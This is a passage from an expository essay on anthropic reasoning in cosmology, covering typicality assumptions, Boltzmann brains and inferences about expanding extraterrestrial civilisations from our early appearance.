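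Friederich agrees that the original example gives us no good reason to doubt that there are Jovians. Our actual background information includes that we are human, so we could not be Jovians, and they do not belong in the reference class. We could try to set that fact aside, but it is unclear what else we would have to set aside, such as results from particle accelerators that humans built. Without so much of our knowledge, we could hardly say how probable the Jovians were to begin with. The example is a good objection to using SSA with a broad reference class and without SIA, but none of these replies relies on that approach.

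### Clones and the charge of a selection fallacy

Hartle and Srednicki use the term "selection fallacy" for calculating as though a physical process had selected us at random. They add that if noticing one's own humanity were like drawing a random being from the solar system, the fact that both of them are human should count as two draws, and the factor of 1/1,000 would become 1/1,000,000. That is plainly wrong, because whether one of them is human is not independent of whether the other is.

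Azhar and colleagues answer with a thought experiment in which scientists make five identical clones of a sleeping man, who does not survive the procedure. They put the clones in rooms numbered 1 to 5 in order of creation, so each clone has a creation number that involves no chance. They also use a random device to give each clone a different second number from 1 to 5. Each clone wakes up knowing all this except his own two numbers.

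Everyone agrees that a clone should give each possible value of the random number a probability of 1/5. If the selection fallacy is a real fallacy, he is not entitled to do the same for his creation number. But suppose the scientists keep cloning each clone, for a hundred rounds in all, until there are 5¹⁰⁰ clones. In every round, each clone guesses both numbers, winning $10 for a correct guess and losing $1 for a wrong one. If they guess at random, on average 99.77 percent of the clones finish with a profit on their creation numbers, and the same percentage on their random numbers. If the scientists had labelled the two numbers only X and Y, the clones could not have told them apart even by pooling all their records.

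This reply seems convincing. Even if a random process produced only one of the numbers, that difference does not help a clone decide how confident to be. The point about two human authors does not support the objection either. The clones' creation numbers are not independent, since no two clones from one batch share a number, but 1/5 is still a sensible probability for each of them.

People also commonly reason this way where no random process exists. Azhar and colleagues mention computer simulations that use "random" numbers from a deterministic formula. *Antropocentric Bias* describes a green ball that came from one of two groups of different sizes. It is natural to think the ball came from the larger group, although no observers are involved.

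Everyone in the clone example knows how many clones there are, so the example supports assigning equal probabilities within a known population but does not help to compare hypotheses that imply different populations.

### Red and blue cycles

Hartle and Srednicki apply the at-least-once rule to their model universe of red and blue cycles, each of which has a chance p of containing an observer. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles and we see red. In one theory all the cycles are red, and in the other only 100 are. The likelihood of each theory is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is its number of red cycles.

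| Chance p of an observer in each cycle | Likelihood if all 1,000 are red | Likelihood if 100 are red | Odds for the all-red theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | 0.99997 | about 1 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.095 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00995 | 0.0010 | about 10 to 1 |

When p is large, the observation provides almost no evidence, as in the earlier example with 10,000 cycles. When p is tiny, there is probably no more than one observer in the universe's whole history, and the odds approach ten to one. Someone who assumed a random draw had placed us in one of the cycles would get the same odds. Hartle and Srednicki warn that this agreement is confusing, because they never assumed a draw.

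Under this rule, the strength of an astronomer's evidence depends on how many other observers there are, even though she will never meet any of them. Seeing red is good evidence for the all-red theory if she is probably alone, but not if there are many others.

Azhar and colleagues call the underlying idea the "principle of required certainty", because it lets us use only what we know for certain about the universe, and they argue that science could not work that way. They use a textbook example in which one urn contains two white balls and eight black ones, and another contains eight white and two black. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball, and finds that it is white. The standard answer is that the probability that she picked the first urn falls from 1/2 to 1/5. But she knows for certain only that her urn contained at least one white ball, which is true of both urns, so under the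 principle of required certainty the probability would stay at 1/2.

Hartle and Srednicki could object that somebody really did draw a ball at random, which they deny happened in our case. Azhar and colleagues' other example is harder to answer. A physicist watches a bottle of unstable particles and counts how many decay in an hour. She learns for certain only that the decay rate isn't zero. In a small universe, the at-least-once rule still lets her estimate the rate, because her experiment happens only once and a particular count is much more probable at some rates than at others. But in a large enough universe, some physicist will get that count at any nonzero rate. She then learns almost nothing from her measurement, even though nothing in her laboratory has changed.

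Srednicki and Hartle later accepted the main point. They wrote that comparing theories by third-person likelihoods is not effective in a very large universe, and proposed another method.

### Testing a theory together with our place in it

Their new proposal is to test theories in combination with an assumption about where we are. They call this assumption a xerographic distribution, ξ. It lists the possible locations of observers like us and gives the probability that we are at each one. Bayes' theorem then applies to the pair:

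P(T, ξ | D) ∝ P(D | T, ξ) × P(T) × P(ξ).

A uniform ξ expresses the assumption that we are typical, and any other ξ expresses a way of being atypical. Srednicki and Hartle argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because if our data occur in many places with different futures, no theory can predict what we will see next without a probability that we are in each place. They also acknowledge that every laboratory measurement involves an assumption of typicality. In a large universe, a few of the many teams that measure a constant of nature will get badly wrong values by chance, and each team assumes that it is probably not one of them.

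They apply the method to the coloured cycles. If ξ is uniform over all observers, the likelihood of seeing red is approximately the fraction of cycles that are red. With p at 0.1, that is 1 under the all-red theory and 0.1 under the other. If ξ is uniform only over observers who see red, the likelihood is nearly 1 under both theories. If someone gives equal priors to all four combinations of theory and distribution, the likelihoods sum to 1 + 1 = 2 for the all-red theory and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for its rival. The odds for the all-red theory are then only about 1.8 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for someone certain that she is typical of all observers.

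Azhar and colleagues object that if we are free to assume we are atypical, we can protect almost any theory. Suppose a theory makes our data extremely improbable in any one place, but the universe is so large that they occur somewhere. We can choose a ξ that places us there, and the likelihood becomes nearly 1. Someone who wanted the microwave background to be five degrees above absolute zero could likewise choose a ξ that places us where somebody measures five. In ordinary laboratory work, scientists don't rescue a theory from a bad result by assuming that the experimenters were extraordinarily unlucky.

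Srednicki and Hartle have a partial defence, because their method also gives every ξ a prior, and a distribution designed afterwards to fit the data could have a very low one. They also favour combinations of theory and ξ that successfully predict new data, which a ξ chosen to fit past data may fail to do. But this defence works only if the priors favour typicality heavily enough, and those priors then serve the same purpose as the typicality assumption. Srednicki and Hartle depart from typicality mainly because of the Boltzmann brain problem, in which they think a uniform ξ would make prediction impossible.

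Friederich objects instead that no observation can test a xerographic distribution. A hypothesis about a coin's bias can be true because the coin has a real bias, but there is no true xerographic distribution apart from the trivial one that gives each observer a probability of 1 of being herself. Suppose one of Bostrom's prisoners learns that her cell is blue. By Srednicki and Hartle's method, the uniform distribution over all hundred prisoners keeps some probability because it allowed for a blue cell, even though it also gives her a 10 percent chance of being in a red one. Friederich thinks she should instead update the distribution itself, giving 1/90 to each blue cell and nothing to the red ones. Typicality is then a starting point for her reasoning, which the evidence neither confirms nor refutes.

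### When typicality does not give the best fit

Azhar wrote several papers questioning typicality before defending it with Guth and Namjoo. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (Azhar 2015) extends the model of coloured cycles to compare many theories and xerographic distributions at once. For any fixed theory, assuming that we are typical of all the observers who share our data gives the highest likelihood. If the theory can also vary, a combination of theory and distribution that includes this assumption can have a lower likelihood than one that does not.

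The simplest example has three cycles, each with a chance p of containing observers. Under a theory in which only one cycle is red, if we assume that we are typical of everyone who sees red, the likelihood of our seeing red is p. Under a theory in which the first two cycles are red, if we assume that we are typical of the observers in those two cycles and could not be in the third, the likelihood is p(2 − p), which is always higher. If p is 0.5, the likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.75.

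In another combination, two of the three cycles are red and we are typical of all observers, whatever they see. The likelihood is then (2/3)p(p² − 3p + 3), which exceeds that of the one-red theory only when p is below about 0.63. Azhar concludes that we should look for the best combination of theory and distribution, and then infer from it how typical we are.

These results are correct, but they are weaker evidence against typicality than they appear. The two-red theory does better mainly because it has more red cycles. If we instead assume that we are typical of everyone who sees red, the theory's likelihood is still p(2 − p), so assuming atypicality gained nothing. The results would matter in practice if there were an independent reason to rule out typicality for the better theory. A high likelihood is also a poor reason to choose a distribution, since we can always get one by assuming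 that we are among the people who see what we see.

*Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (Azhar, 2016) raises a more practical difficulty. It uses simplified models of dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity helps hold galaxies together, which may consist mainly of one kind of particle or several. In some of these models, if we consider only regions with the total density of dark matter that we observe, assuming we are typical leads us to expect several kinds, while some ways of being atypical lead us to expect one. If we consider all regions, these predictions are reversed. Finding several kinds would therefore not tell us whether we were typical of the narrower set of regions or atypical of the wider one. In *Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015), Azhar argues that we cannot say exactly which observers in a theory correspond to us, but that it is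 presumptuous either to ignore typicality or to assume it automatically.

### Whether ignorance gives definite probabilities

Norton, who could find no justification for inductions about the shape of spacetime beyond our view, also objects to getting definite probabilities out of ignorance. Suppose a prisoner is in cell A, B or C and has no information about which. If she gives each cell a probability of 1/3, she must also consider "A or B" twice as probable as C, a definite claim for which she has no evidence. If she had divided the possibilities into "C" and "not C" instead, she might have given each a probability of 1/2.

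Azhar and colleagues discuss a similar position, that an observer who doesn't know which observer she is should admit that she doesn't know the probabilities. They reply that "we do not know" is a possible answer to nearly any question, including what the capital of Kazakhstan is, but that there may be a more informative one. Someone in the path of a tornado has to run in some direction, so her best estimate of where it is going is more useful than no estimate.

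This shows that we sometimes need a number, but not that we can get one from the evidence. In cosmology, however, the observer is not completely ignorant, because the theory she is testing implies how many observers there are and what they find. She still has to decide what to count, and Garriga and Vilenkin list four units that cosmologists and philosophers have used: civilisations, observers, observations and brief moments of an observer's experience. Not knowing which one we are is no reason to assign equal probabilities to the members of one of these groups rather than another, so Norton's objection still applies to that choice.

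### What a bet can prove

Several of these disagreements are about what our evidence is. Under Hartle and Srednicki's original rule, it is that someone has our data, while their critics say it is that we have them. People who accept SIA also count their own existence as evidence about how many observers there are, and most of their opponents do not. Other disagreements are about what a first-person probability is for, and these remain even when everyone accepts the same evidence. Arguments about bets are useful because each side has to say what would count as success.

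Azhar and colleagues borrow an example from Vilenkin in which everyone at a conference wears a hat. Eighty percent of the hats are white and the rest are black. People can see every hat except their own, and each has to bet £100 on the colour of their own. If they all assume they are typical and bet on white, 80 percent of them win, compared with about half if they all guess at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7 percent of the people who always bet on white are ahead.

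Bostrom makes a related argument about the prisoners. Suppose each of them is 80 percent confident that her cell is blue, and would therefore accept 80 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it is. A bookmaker buys a ticket from each of the hundred prisoners for £80 in total and collects £90. If they are all 95 percent confident, he sells them the same tickets for £95 in total and pays out £90. Only a confidence of 90 percent protects the group from a certain loss. Friederich notes that the argument does not explain why the reference class should contain exactly the prisoners, rather than only some of them or other people as well.

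Azhar and colleagues extend the argument to scientific measurements. They imagine many observers who measure the same quantity with a typical error of one percent. Some assume they are typical, while others assume their results tend to be 10 percent too high and correct for it. About 95 percent of the first group get within two percent of the truth, compared with about three in a thousand trillion of the second.

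All these arguments are about how a group does when everyone in it follows the same rule, so they do not prove that any one person will win. A woman in a black hat who bets on white is certain to lose, even though 80 percent of her colleagues win. To base her own confidence on the group's success rate, she must assume that she has no more reason than anyone else to count herself among the losers. That assumption is the principle of indifference again, so a bet cannot prove the principle to someone who rejects it. The bet does show that more people would lose if everyone with her information guessed instead of following the principle.

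Even people who accept indifference can reasonably bet at different odds. Garriga and Vilenkin imagine equal numbers of large and small civilisations, whose citizens don't know which kind they live in. Each civilisation has one astronomer, who is about to make an observation that will reveal its size. Suppose large civilisations have 900 citizens and small ones have 100. Half of the astronomers live in large civilisations, so an astronomer should put the chance that hers is large at 0.5. But 90 percent of citizens live in large civilisations, so an ordinary citizen should put it at 0.9. The astronomer should advise the citizens to use 0.9 while using 0.5 herself. Garriga and Vilenkin add that one person might bet differently for herself than for her whole civilisation. This is relevant to Hartle and Srednicki's first step, in which "we" are a scientific community rather than individuals.

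The choice of goal matters most when the number of observers is uncertain. Suppose a fair coin decides whether one person or a million people wake in a sealed room, and everyone who wakes must guess which happened. If they want as many people as possible to be right on average, they should all guess a million, because that guess gives a million correct answers half the time, while guessing one gives a single correct answer half the time. If they want the largest fraction of the people who wake to be right, the two guesses are equally good, since each makes everyone right half the time. The first goal corresponds to SIA and the second to SSA with only people who are awake in the reference class. Azhar and colleagues assume we already know which universe is real when they argue about the fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions, so their argument does not settle which goal to adopt.

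## Order by chance and what it predicts outside the ordered patch

In the 1890s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that all the order we see might be a temporary accident in a universe that is almost entirely disordered. Observers could live only in the patches where such accidents had happened, so they would always find order around them. Boltzmann credited the idea to a former assistant, Dr Schütz. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, calls it arguably the first use of the anthropic principle in modern science.

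Boltzmann was defending his explanation of the second law of thermodynamics, which holds that the disorder of an isolated system never decreases. He had traced the law to the random motions of molecules, but the laws that govern molecules work equally well forwards and backwards in time. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) recounts the resulting objection, which goes back to his colleague Josef Loschmidt. If statistics imply that disorder grows towards the future, they should also imply that it grows towards the past. Ernst Zermelo also objected that, by a theorem of Henri Poincaré, a system with a limited range of possible states eventually returns very close to any state it has been in, so its disorder cannot increase for ever.

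Both points hold in the fluctuation proposal. The universe as a whole has no direction of time, but patches of it occasionally become ordered by chance and then disordered again. Creatures living in such a patch call the direction of time toward greater order "the past", much as people all over the Earth call the direction toward its centre "down".

### Why small fluctuations are the common ones

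Boltzmann's measure of disorder is entropy:

S = k log W.

Here W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale, and k is a constant that physicists often set to 1. There are far more ways to spread gas molecules through a room than to pack them into one half of it, so the spread-out gas has the higher entropy. A system that moves at random among its arrangements will sometimes reach a state of lower entropy. If the drop in entropy is ΔS, the probability of finding the system there is roughly proportional to e^(−ΔS).

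For the gas, this formula agrees with simple counting. Each molecule has a 1/2 chance of being in the left half of the room, so N molecules are all there with probability (1/2)^N. That is 1 in 1,024 for ten molecules, about one in a million for twenty, and about one in 10³⁰ for a hundred. An ordinary volume of gas has about 10²⁴ molecules, so nobody will ever see them all in the left half, but it would happen in a universe that lasted long enough.

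The same arithmetic applies to the gas's past. Suppose we know only that a hundred molecules are now all in the left half of the room. They were almost certainly more spread out a moment ago. They might instead have expanded from a smaller space, such as a quarter of the room, but by chance they would all be in a given quarter only once for every 10³⁰ times they were all in the half.

### A row of tiles

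This implies that if our surroundings are a fluctuation, as Boltzmann proposed, they should be the smallest one that could contain us. Arthur Eddington pointed this out in 1931, using the example of a universe with mathematical physicists in it, which should be as disordered as it can be without making them impossible. Our universe is far more orderly than that.

*Richard Feynman on Boltzmann Brains* (Carroll, 2008) reproduces a passage from Feynman's undergraduate lectures in which he turns the point into a prediction. Feynman imagined a box of black and white molecules, mixed at random. Someone looks at one corner and finds the two colours separated. If chance separated them, the most likely fluctuation affected only that corner, so the rest of the box should still be mixed. The fluctuation proposal therefore predicts that we will find disorder whenever we look at a new part of the world.

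Suppose each tile in a row is black or white, and either a fair coin decided each tile's colour or a law makes them all match. An observer can exist only if the 20 tiles around her match, but her existence does not depend on any others. If the row is long enough, observers will exist under both hypotheses, and every one of them will be surrounded by 20 matching tiles, so those tiles give her no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

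Coins and the law predict different things about the tiles farther out. If coins decided the colours, each new tile has a 1/2 chance of matching, and on average she will find only one more match in a given direction before the first mismatch. The probability that the next ten all match is then (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, whereas under the law it is 1. Ten more matches therefore favour the law by 1,024 to one, and twenty by about a million to one. This assumes that she is not specially placed among the observers in the row, since one in 1,024 of them would see ten more matches by luck.

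Boltzmann imagined ordered patches about the size of our galaxy. Astronomers have since found a vast number of other orderly galaxies, which life on Earth does not seem to need. Each one is strong evidence that the order we see did not arise by chance, because a galaxy contains so many particles that chance would be extremely unlikely to order them.

The test is much better at refuting chance than at showing how far the order extends. Suppose someone painted a thousand tiles white and left the rest to chance. An observer well inside the painted stretch would also find ten more matching tiles, so her evidence would favour this hypothesis over pure chance by 1,024 to one, just as it favours a universal law. To choose between a painted stretch and a universal law, she would need to see past the end of the stretch or have a theory of how the tiles got their colours.

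### The assumption of a low-entropy past

Feynman concluded that the order we see is left over from the way things started. Boltzmann had also suggested that the universe might have begun in a very improbable state, though nobody could prove it. The modern version, which the philosopher David Albert calls the past hypothesis, is that the universe had very low entropy shortly after the Big Bang.

A low-entropy beginning would explain why newly observed places turn out to be orderly, because they all developed from it. It also supports our usual assumption that records are evidence about the past. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) gives the example of a half-melted ice cream that one remembers as having been more frozen. By Boltzmann's statistics alone, the frozen ice cream is a very unlikely earlier state, so the memory is probably false. Similarly, if chance produced a photograph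 of a birthday party, there is no reason to think there was a party. If the universe began in a low-entropy state, the photograph most likely exists because someone took it.

The past hypothesis does not explain why the universe began with low entropy, and Feynman admitted that we do not understand the reason. But the fluctuation proposal does no better. According to *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025), it is unconvincing partly because observers in such a fluctuation could not rely on their memories as evidence of their actual past.

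### Boltzmann brains

If chance favours the smallest fluctuation that contains an observer, that fluctuation need not include a galaxy, a planet or even a body. In 2004 Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo took the argument to its limit, in which the ordered patch is a single brain that assembles by chance in otherwise disordered surroundings. Such a brain, which became known as a Boltzmann brain, could have any memories, including yours, and would usually fall apart almost at once.

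On a planet with a star to supply it with energy, evolution is much more likely than chance to produce a brain. But in a universe that starts out disordered, chance would first have to produce the planet and the star, which would take a vastly larger fluctuation than producing a brain directly.

A brain that formed by chance would probably form gradually. Aguirre, Carroll and Johnson (2011) argue in *Out of equilibrium* that the likeliest way for an object to form by chance is the reverse of the way it would decay. They imagine a grand piano that slowly falls apart in a sealed box and eventually becomes a hot gas. If the piano ever reassembles, it will probably do so over about 10³⁵ years, with splinters joining into planks and broken strings whipping back into place.

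For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had little reason to worry about brains forming by chance. They expected the universe either to collapse, probably long before any could form, or to expand until it was empty. The discovery that the expansion is accelerating changed this. If the cosmological constant never changes, space will empty out, but according to quantum theory its temperature will always stay slightly above absolute zero. It might then behave like Boltzmann's eternal gas.

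Carroll roughly estimates how many brains this would produce. A working brain needs at least about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, which have as much energy as about 10⁶⁶ particles of the faint radiation in empty space. Making the brain uses up those particles and so lowers the entropy by about 10⁶⁶. Brains therefore appear at a rate of around e^(−10⁶⁶), which is so small that it hardly matters whether the rate is per second or per billion years. The table compares two universes, each about as large as the region we can see.

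| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in seconds | about 10¹⁸ | about e^(10¹²²) |
| Ordinary observers | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ |
| Boltzmann brains | practically none | about e^(10¹²²) |

The outcome depends only on whether brains can form by chance and whether the universe lasts long enough for them to do so. The wide range for ordinary observers, who evolve after a Big Bang, does not affect it.

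Both conditions might fail. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space settles into an unchanging quantum state, so nothing fluctuates, though this depends on a disputed view of what happens inside such a state. Empty space might also decay before any brains form, but it would have to decay quickly because the space between the decaying regions keeps expanding. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani, 2026) describes a universe whose energy levels are all multiples of one small unit, which makes its history repeat exactly. The next Big Bang then arrives after relatively few small fluctuations, and most observers are ordinary.

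### Theories that undermine their own evidence

Many cosmologists reject any theory in which Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. They usually argue that we would then probably be Boltzmann brains, and we can see that we are not. Carroll agrees that we should reject such theories but thinks this argument is wrong. Our arms, legs and telescopes show that we are not bare brains in a void, but they do not rule out that we are chance fluctuations, because in a universe dominated by chance, most observers with exactly our experiences would be fluctuations.

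Carroll objects that such a theory is "cognitively unstable". Suppose a physicist comes to believe it because of her supernova data and her knowledge of quantum theory. The theory implies that she is probably a fluctuation and that her memories of the data and the physics are accidents, so she has no reason to believe it. The theory might be true, but nobody could be justified in believing it on the evidence. Carroll recommends giving it a prior probability of zero or very nearly zero.

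Azhar and colleagues agree that nobody could justifiably believe such a theory, but they reject it on a different ground. They think there is no logically sound way to show that it is false, and that scientists should drop it because it is useless. Suppose that everyone in my subjective state is an ordinary observer under theory T₁, but only one in a trillion is under theory T₂, and that the two theories start out equally probable. If I treat myself as a random member of that group, the possibilities are:

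| | I am an ordinary observer and can do science | I am a Boltzmann brain and cannot |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ is true | 0.5 | 0 |
| T₂ is true | 0.0000000000005 | almost 0.5 |

T₂ is still as probable as T₁. But if T₂ is true, I almost certainly cannot do science, so pursuing it is pointless. On this view, Carroll's prior of zero is a mistake because it treats the theory as hard to believe, when the problem is that nobody could use it.

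This seems the better ground. How long empty space lasts does not depend on whether we need our memories to be reliable, and a prior of zero would make us certain about the distant future without any observation of it. Someone who assumes that she can do science should prefer T₁, by a trillion to one in this example. If T₁ predicts that empty space will decay, she should expect the decay too, but her confidence will depend on that assumption as well as on her physics.

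In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) accepts that these theories are unstable in Carroll's sense but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule them out. Azhar and colleagues doubt this, because a reader who might be a Boltzmann brain could not trust herself to check the reasoning. Srednicki and Hartle keep the theories and assume that we are close to a Big Bang, where ordinary observers live. Carroll calls this cheating, because it relies on a fact about our location that we cannot check.

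The instability does not remove every sceptical worry. In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard agrees that nobody should conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain, since her only grounds would be scientific reports that the conclusion gives her reason to distrust. But Pittard argues that if the scientific evidence seemed to favour a universe full of such brains, she would have reason to suspect that she had been misled about the evidence in some other way. Showing that she is not a Boltzmann brain would not answer this more modest doubt.

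### Two premises that critics deny

In *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, Norton (2022) argues that physics does not guarantee that brains can form by chance. One argument that they can uses Poincaré's recurrence theorem, but the theorem requires a finite range of possible states, which an infinite universe may not have. Another is that brains can decay, so the reverse process must also be possible. Norton replies that the laws of physics may not be reversible, since the weak nuclear force does not work the same way in both directions of time and quantum measurement may be irreversible. Even if the laws are reversible, the argument must also assume that a brain growing younger could stop doing so and begin to age normally.

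These objections show that the argument needs more physics than its defenders sometimes admit, but some are stronger than others. Carroll's version requires only that small parts of the universe pass through all their possible states, not that the whole universe return to an earlier one. Carroll finds this assumption very reasonable but knows of no theorem that proves it. Aguirre and colleagues allow for the weak force by reversing time, exchanging matter for antimatter, and swapping left and right all at once, a combined reversal that the known laws respect. Norton's point about measurement remains open.

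Norton also points out that most brains formed by chance would be "batty". We remember that the sun rose on each of the past 365 days. A random memory could include or omit each sunrise, which gives 2³⁶⁵, or about 10¹¹⁰, possible patterns, and only one is ours. If we compare ourselves with all Boltzmann brains, our orderly memories are therefore strong evidence that we are not among them. But Carroll compares us only with observers whose memories match ours. Dividing e^(10¹²²) brains by 10¹¹⁰ still leaves far more matching brains than ordinary observers.

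In *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) deny a different premise, that we should infer the history of entropy from its present value alone. Entropy is like the height of a hiker who wanders at random over a high plateau with a few valleys. If we know only that she is in a valley today, she was probably higher up yesterday. If we also know that she was much deeper in the valley a week ago, she has probably been climbing since. The laws of motion do not determine whether we should use only the present value or an earlier one as well.

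The argument for Boltzmann brains uses only today's entropy, while the past hypothesis uses only the entropy at the Big Bang. Wolpert and colleagues think both are selective and that we should use every value we have good reason to trust. Using both values rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. It may also imply that entropy was falling just before the present, although it would have risen overall since the Big Bang.

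They do not claim to have refuted the hypothesis. Our evidence about the Big Bang consists of present records, and the only known reason to trust records depends on the second law, which we know about from records. This reasoning is circular, and avoiding the circularity requires an assumption. They also argue that self-undermining reasoning shows only that its premises cannot all be true, not which of them is false.

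Their example of a fluctuation that does not undermine itself is a universe whose entropy reached its minimum in the year 1000. All earlier history would be fictitious, but records since then would be accurate, including those of every modern experiment. Carroll's objection does not apply to this hypothesis, but Feynman's test does. Someone who trusts the last thousand years of records can check whether newly found fossils and galaxies fit the same older history. If chance had arranged them, we would not expect them to agree, unless the hypothesis specified every fossil and galaxy in advance.

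### Why another look does not help someone who doubts all memory

Feynman's test takes time, so when an observer uncovers the tenth tile, she knows about the first nine only from memory. Carroll imagines a scientist who tries to prove that she is not a fluctuation by waiting a second and checking that the microwave background is still there. But in a universe dominated by chance fluctuations, most observers who seem to remember making that check never made it.

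Suppose a pattern of 100 tiles in a row can spell out the message "a million more tiles matched". If coin flips determine the colours, the pattern appears at a given place with probability (1/2)¹⁰⁰, while a million more matching tiles appear with probability (1/2)^1,000,000, which is smaller by a factor of 2^999,900. Nearly every such message in that row is therefore false. If the row is long enough, some observers will have the message whether or not the tiles match. An observer who trusts the message has overwhelming evidence against chance, but she has none if she treats its existence as her only evidence and compares herself only with others who have it.

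A better telescope would only give her more messages, so to get any further she has to assume something about how her present experience is connected to other times. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that she would need such an assumption even if the universe contained no Boltzmann brains, because without some prior preference for orderly explanations we would have to conclude that we were probably Boltzmann brains anyway. On this view, the number of Boltzmann brains a theory predicts is no reason to reject it.

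The physicist Markus Müller defends a similar position in a debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen (McQueen and Müller 2026, *Realism about the external world*). He argues that what an observer should expect next depends on the simplest continuation of her present state, not on how many copies of that state exist. A second of ordinary life is a simpler continuation than sudden dissolution, so she should expect ordinary life. McQueen objects that her full state may include more than she is aware of. If she were a Boltzmann brain, the outer layers of her cortex might already show traces of the disorder around her, and dissolution might then be the simplest continuation.

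## Inferring how common life is beyond our view

Astronomers have searched for other civilisations for decades and found none. How much we can infer from this depends on the kind of civilisation, because we could easily have missed many that stayed near their own stars. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model how life arises, evolves and dies out on planets, and conclude that if Earth's history is typical, the lack of contact is probably not a paradox.

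A civilisation that spread from galaxy to galaxy and visibly changed them would be much easier to detect, even billions of light years away. But a selection effect makes us less likely to see one, because if such a civilisation had taken over our galaxy long ago, we would probably never have evolved.

### Why an expanding civilisation is hard to catch in the act

Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away starts to expand in all directions at 90 percent of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from the start of the expansion takes 1 billion years to reach us, and the front takes 1/0.9, or 1.11 billion, so it arrives about 110 million years after the light. People here would see no sign of the civilisation until the light arrived, and once the front arrived there would be no untouched planet here for anyone like us to evolve on.

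*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses this effect in a model of "grabby" civilisations. These all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent newcomers like us from arising there.

Formulas in Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, show how strong the effect is. Let v be the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. Of all the civilisations that could have started early enough and near enough for us to see them by now, a fraction v³ would also have reached us. The cube appears because a front moving at speed v fills a sphere v³ times as large as light does in the same time. If civilisations start at random places and have filled a fraction f of space, the chance that an observer in the remaining space sees none of them is

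P(empty sky) = (1 − f)^((1 − v³)/v³).

The table takes f to be 45 percent.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Warning from a billion light years away | Observers in unfilled space who see an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 billion years | 1.5 percent |
| 0.75 | 330 million years | 44 percent |
| 0.9 | 110 million years | 80 percent |
| 0.99 | 10 million years | 98 percent |

Civilisations that expand quickly could occupy nearly half of space while most observers outside them saw no sign of them. If they expanded slowly, almost all of those observers would see them. Because we see none, Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations, if any exist, expand at more than half the speed of light. The empty sky is not evidence that they exist, since we would see the same sky if there were none.

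### What our early date might imply

The case for their existence is based on when we appeared. In 1983 Carter suggested that evolution had to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all in a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times longer is a million times more likely to produce a civilisation.

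The Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. On the rare planets that complete every hard step in time, each step and the time left over at the end have the same average length. If the Earth is habitable for 5.4 billion years in total, each interval should last about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. The Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which gives an n of 3.9, while life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value.

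Most stars are smaller than the Sun and last longer, some about two thousand times longer. If their planets can support life, nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent would appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are so early, because they would soon fill the universe and prevent anyone like us from arising later. Fitting the model to the date of our appearance suggests that they already control 40 to 50 percent of space, and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

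This argument is weaker than the one about the empty sky. It depends on the hard steps, which other scientists dispute, and on small stars having habitable planets. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) uses a different estimate of when civilisations appear and finds that we arrived only slightly before the average even if nobody expands.

The argument also treats our date as a random draw from the dates of all civilisations, including future ones. Someone who combines SSA with SIA counts only the observers who share her evidence, which includes the date. She can therefore ignore how many civilisations might arise trillions of years from now, and she needs no special explanation for our early date.

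### How much of the universe could already be full

In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that self-replicating probes could cross the Galaxy in much less time than the Galaxy has existed. Since none have taken over the solar system, they concluded that nobody in the Galaxy had ever launched any. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) extends the argument to the whole universe without using hard steps.

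Kipping's model has three parameters: the rate λ at which each galaxy launches a wave of probes, the speed u of the waves, and the earliest date a wave can start. It assumes that the rate is constant and that galaxies are spread evenly on large scales. A galaxy that launches a wave or is reached by one changes immediately and permanently, and stops producing observers like us. The change does not have to be visible from a distance.

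The filled fraction is the share of galaxies that have changed by now:

f = 1 − exp(−X_self − X_wave).

X_self is the expected number of launches within a given galaxy, which is λ multiplied by the time available. X_wave is the expected number of launches elsewhere early enough and near enough for their waves to have reached that galaxy, and is proportional to λu³. The exponential is the chance that the galaxy has had no launch of its own and that no wave has reached it.

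Waves can fill the universe even if very few galaxies launch them. Suppose launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Half of all galaxies would then have been changed by now if one in a million had ever launched a wave. If the waves travel close to the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. Ten times as many launches would raise that fraction from 50 percent to 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 percent.

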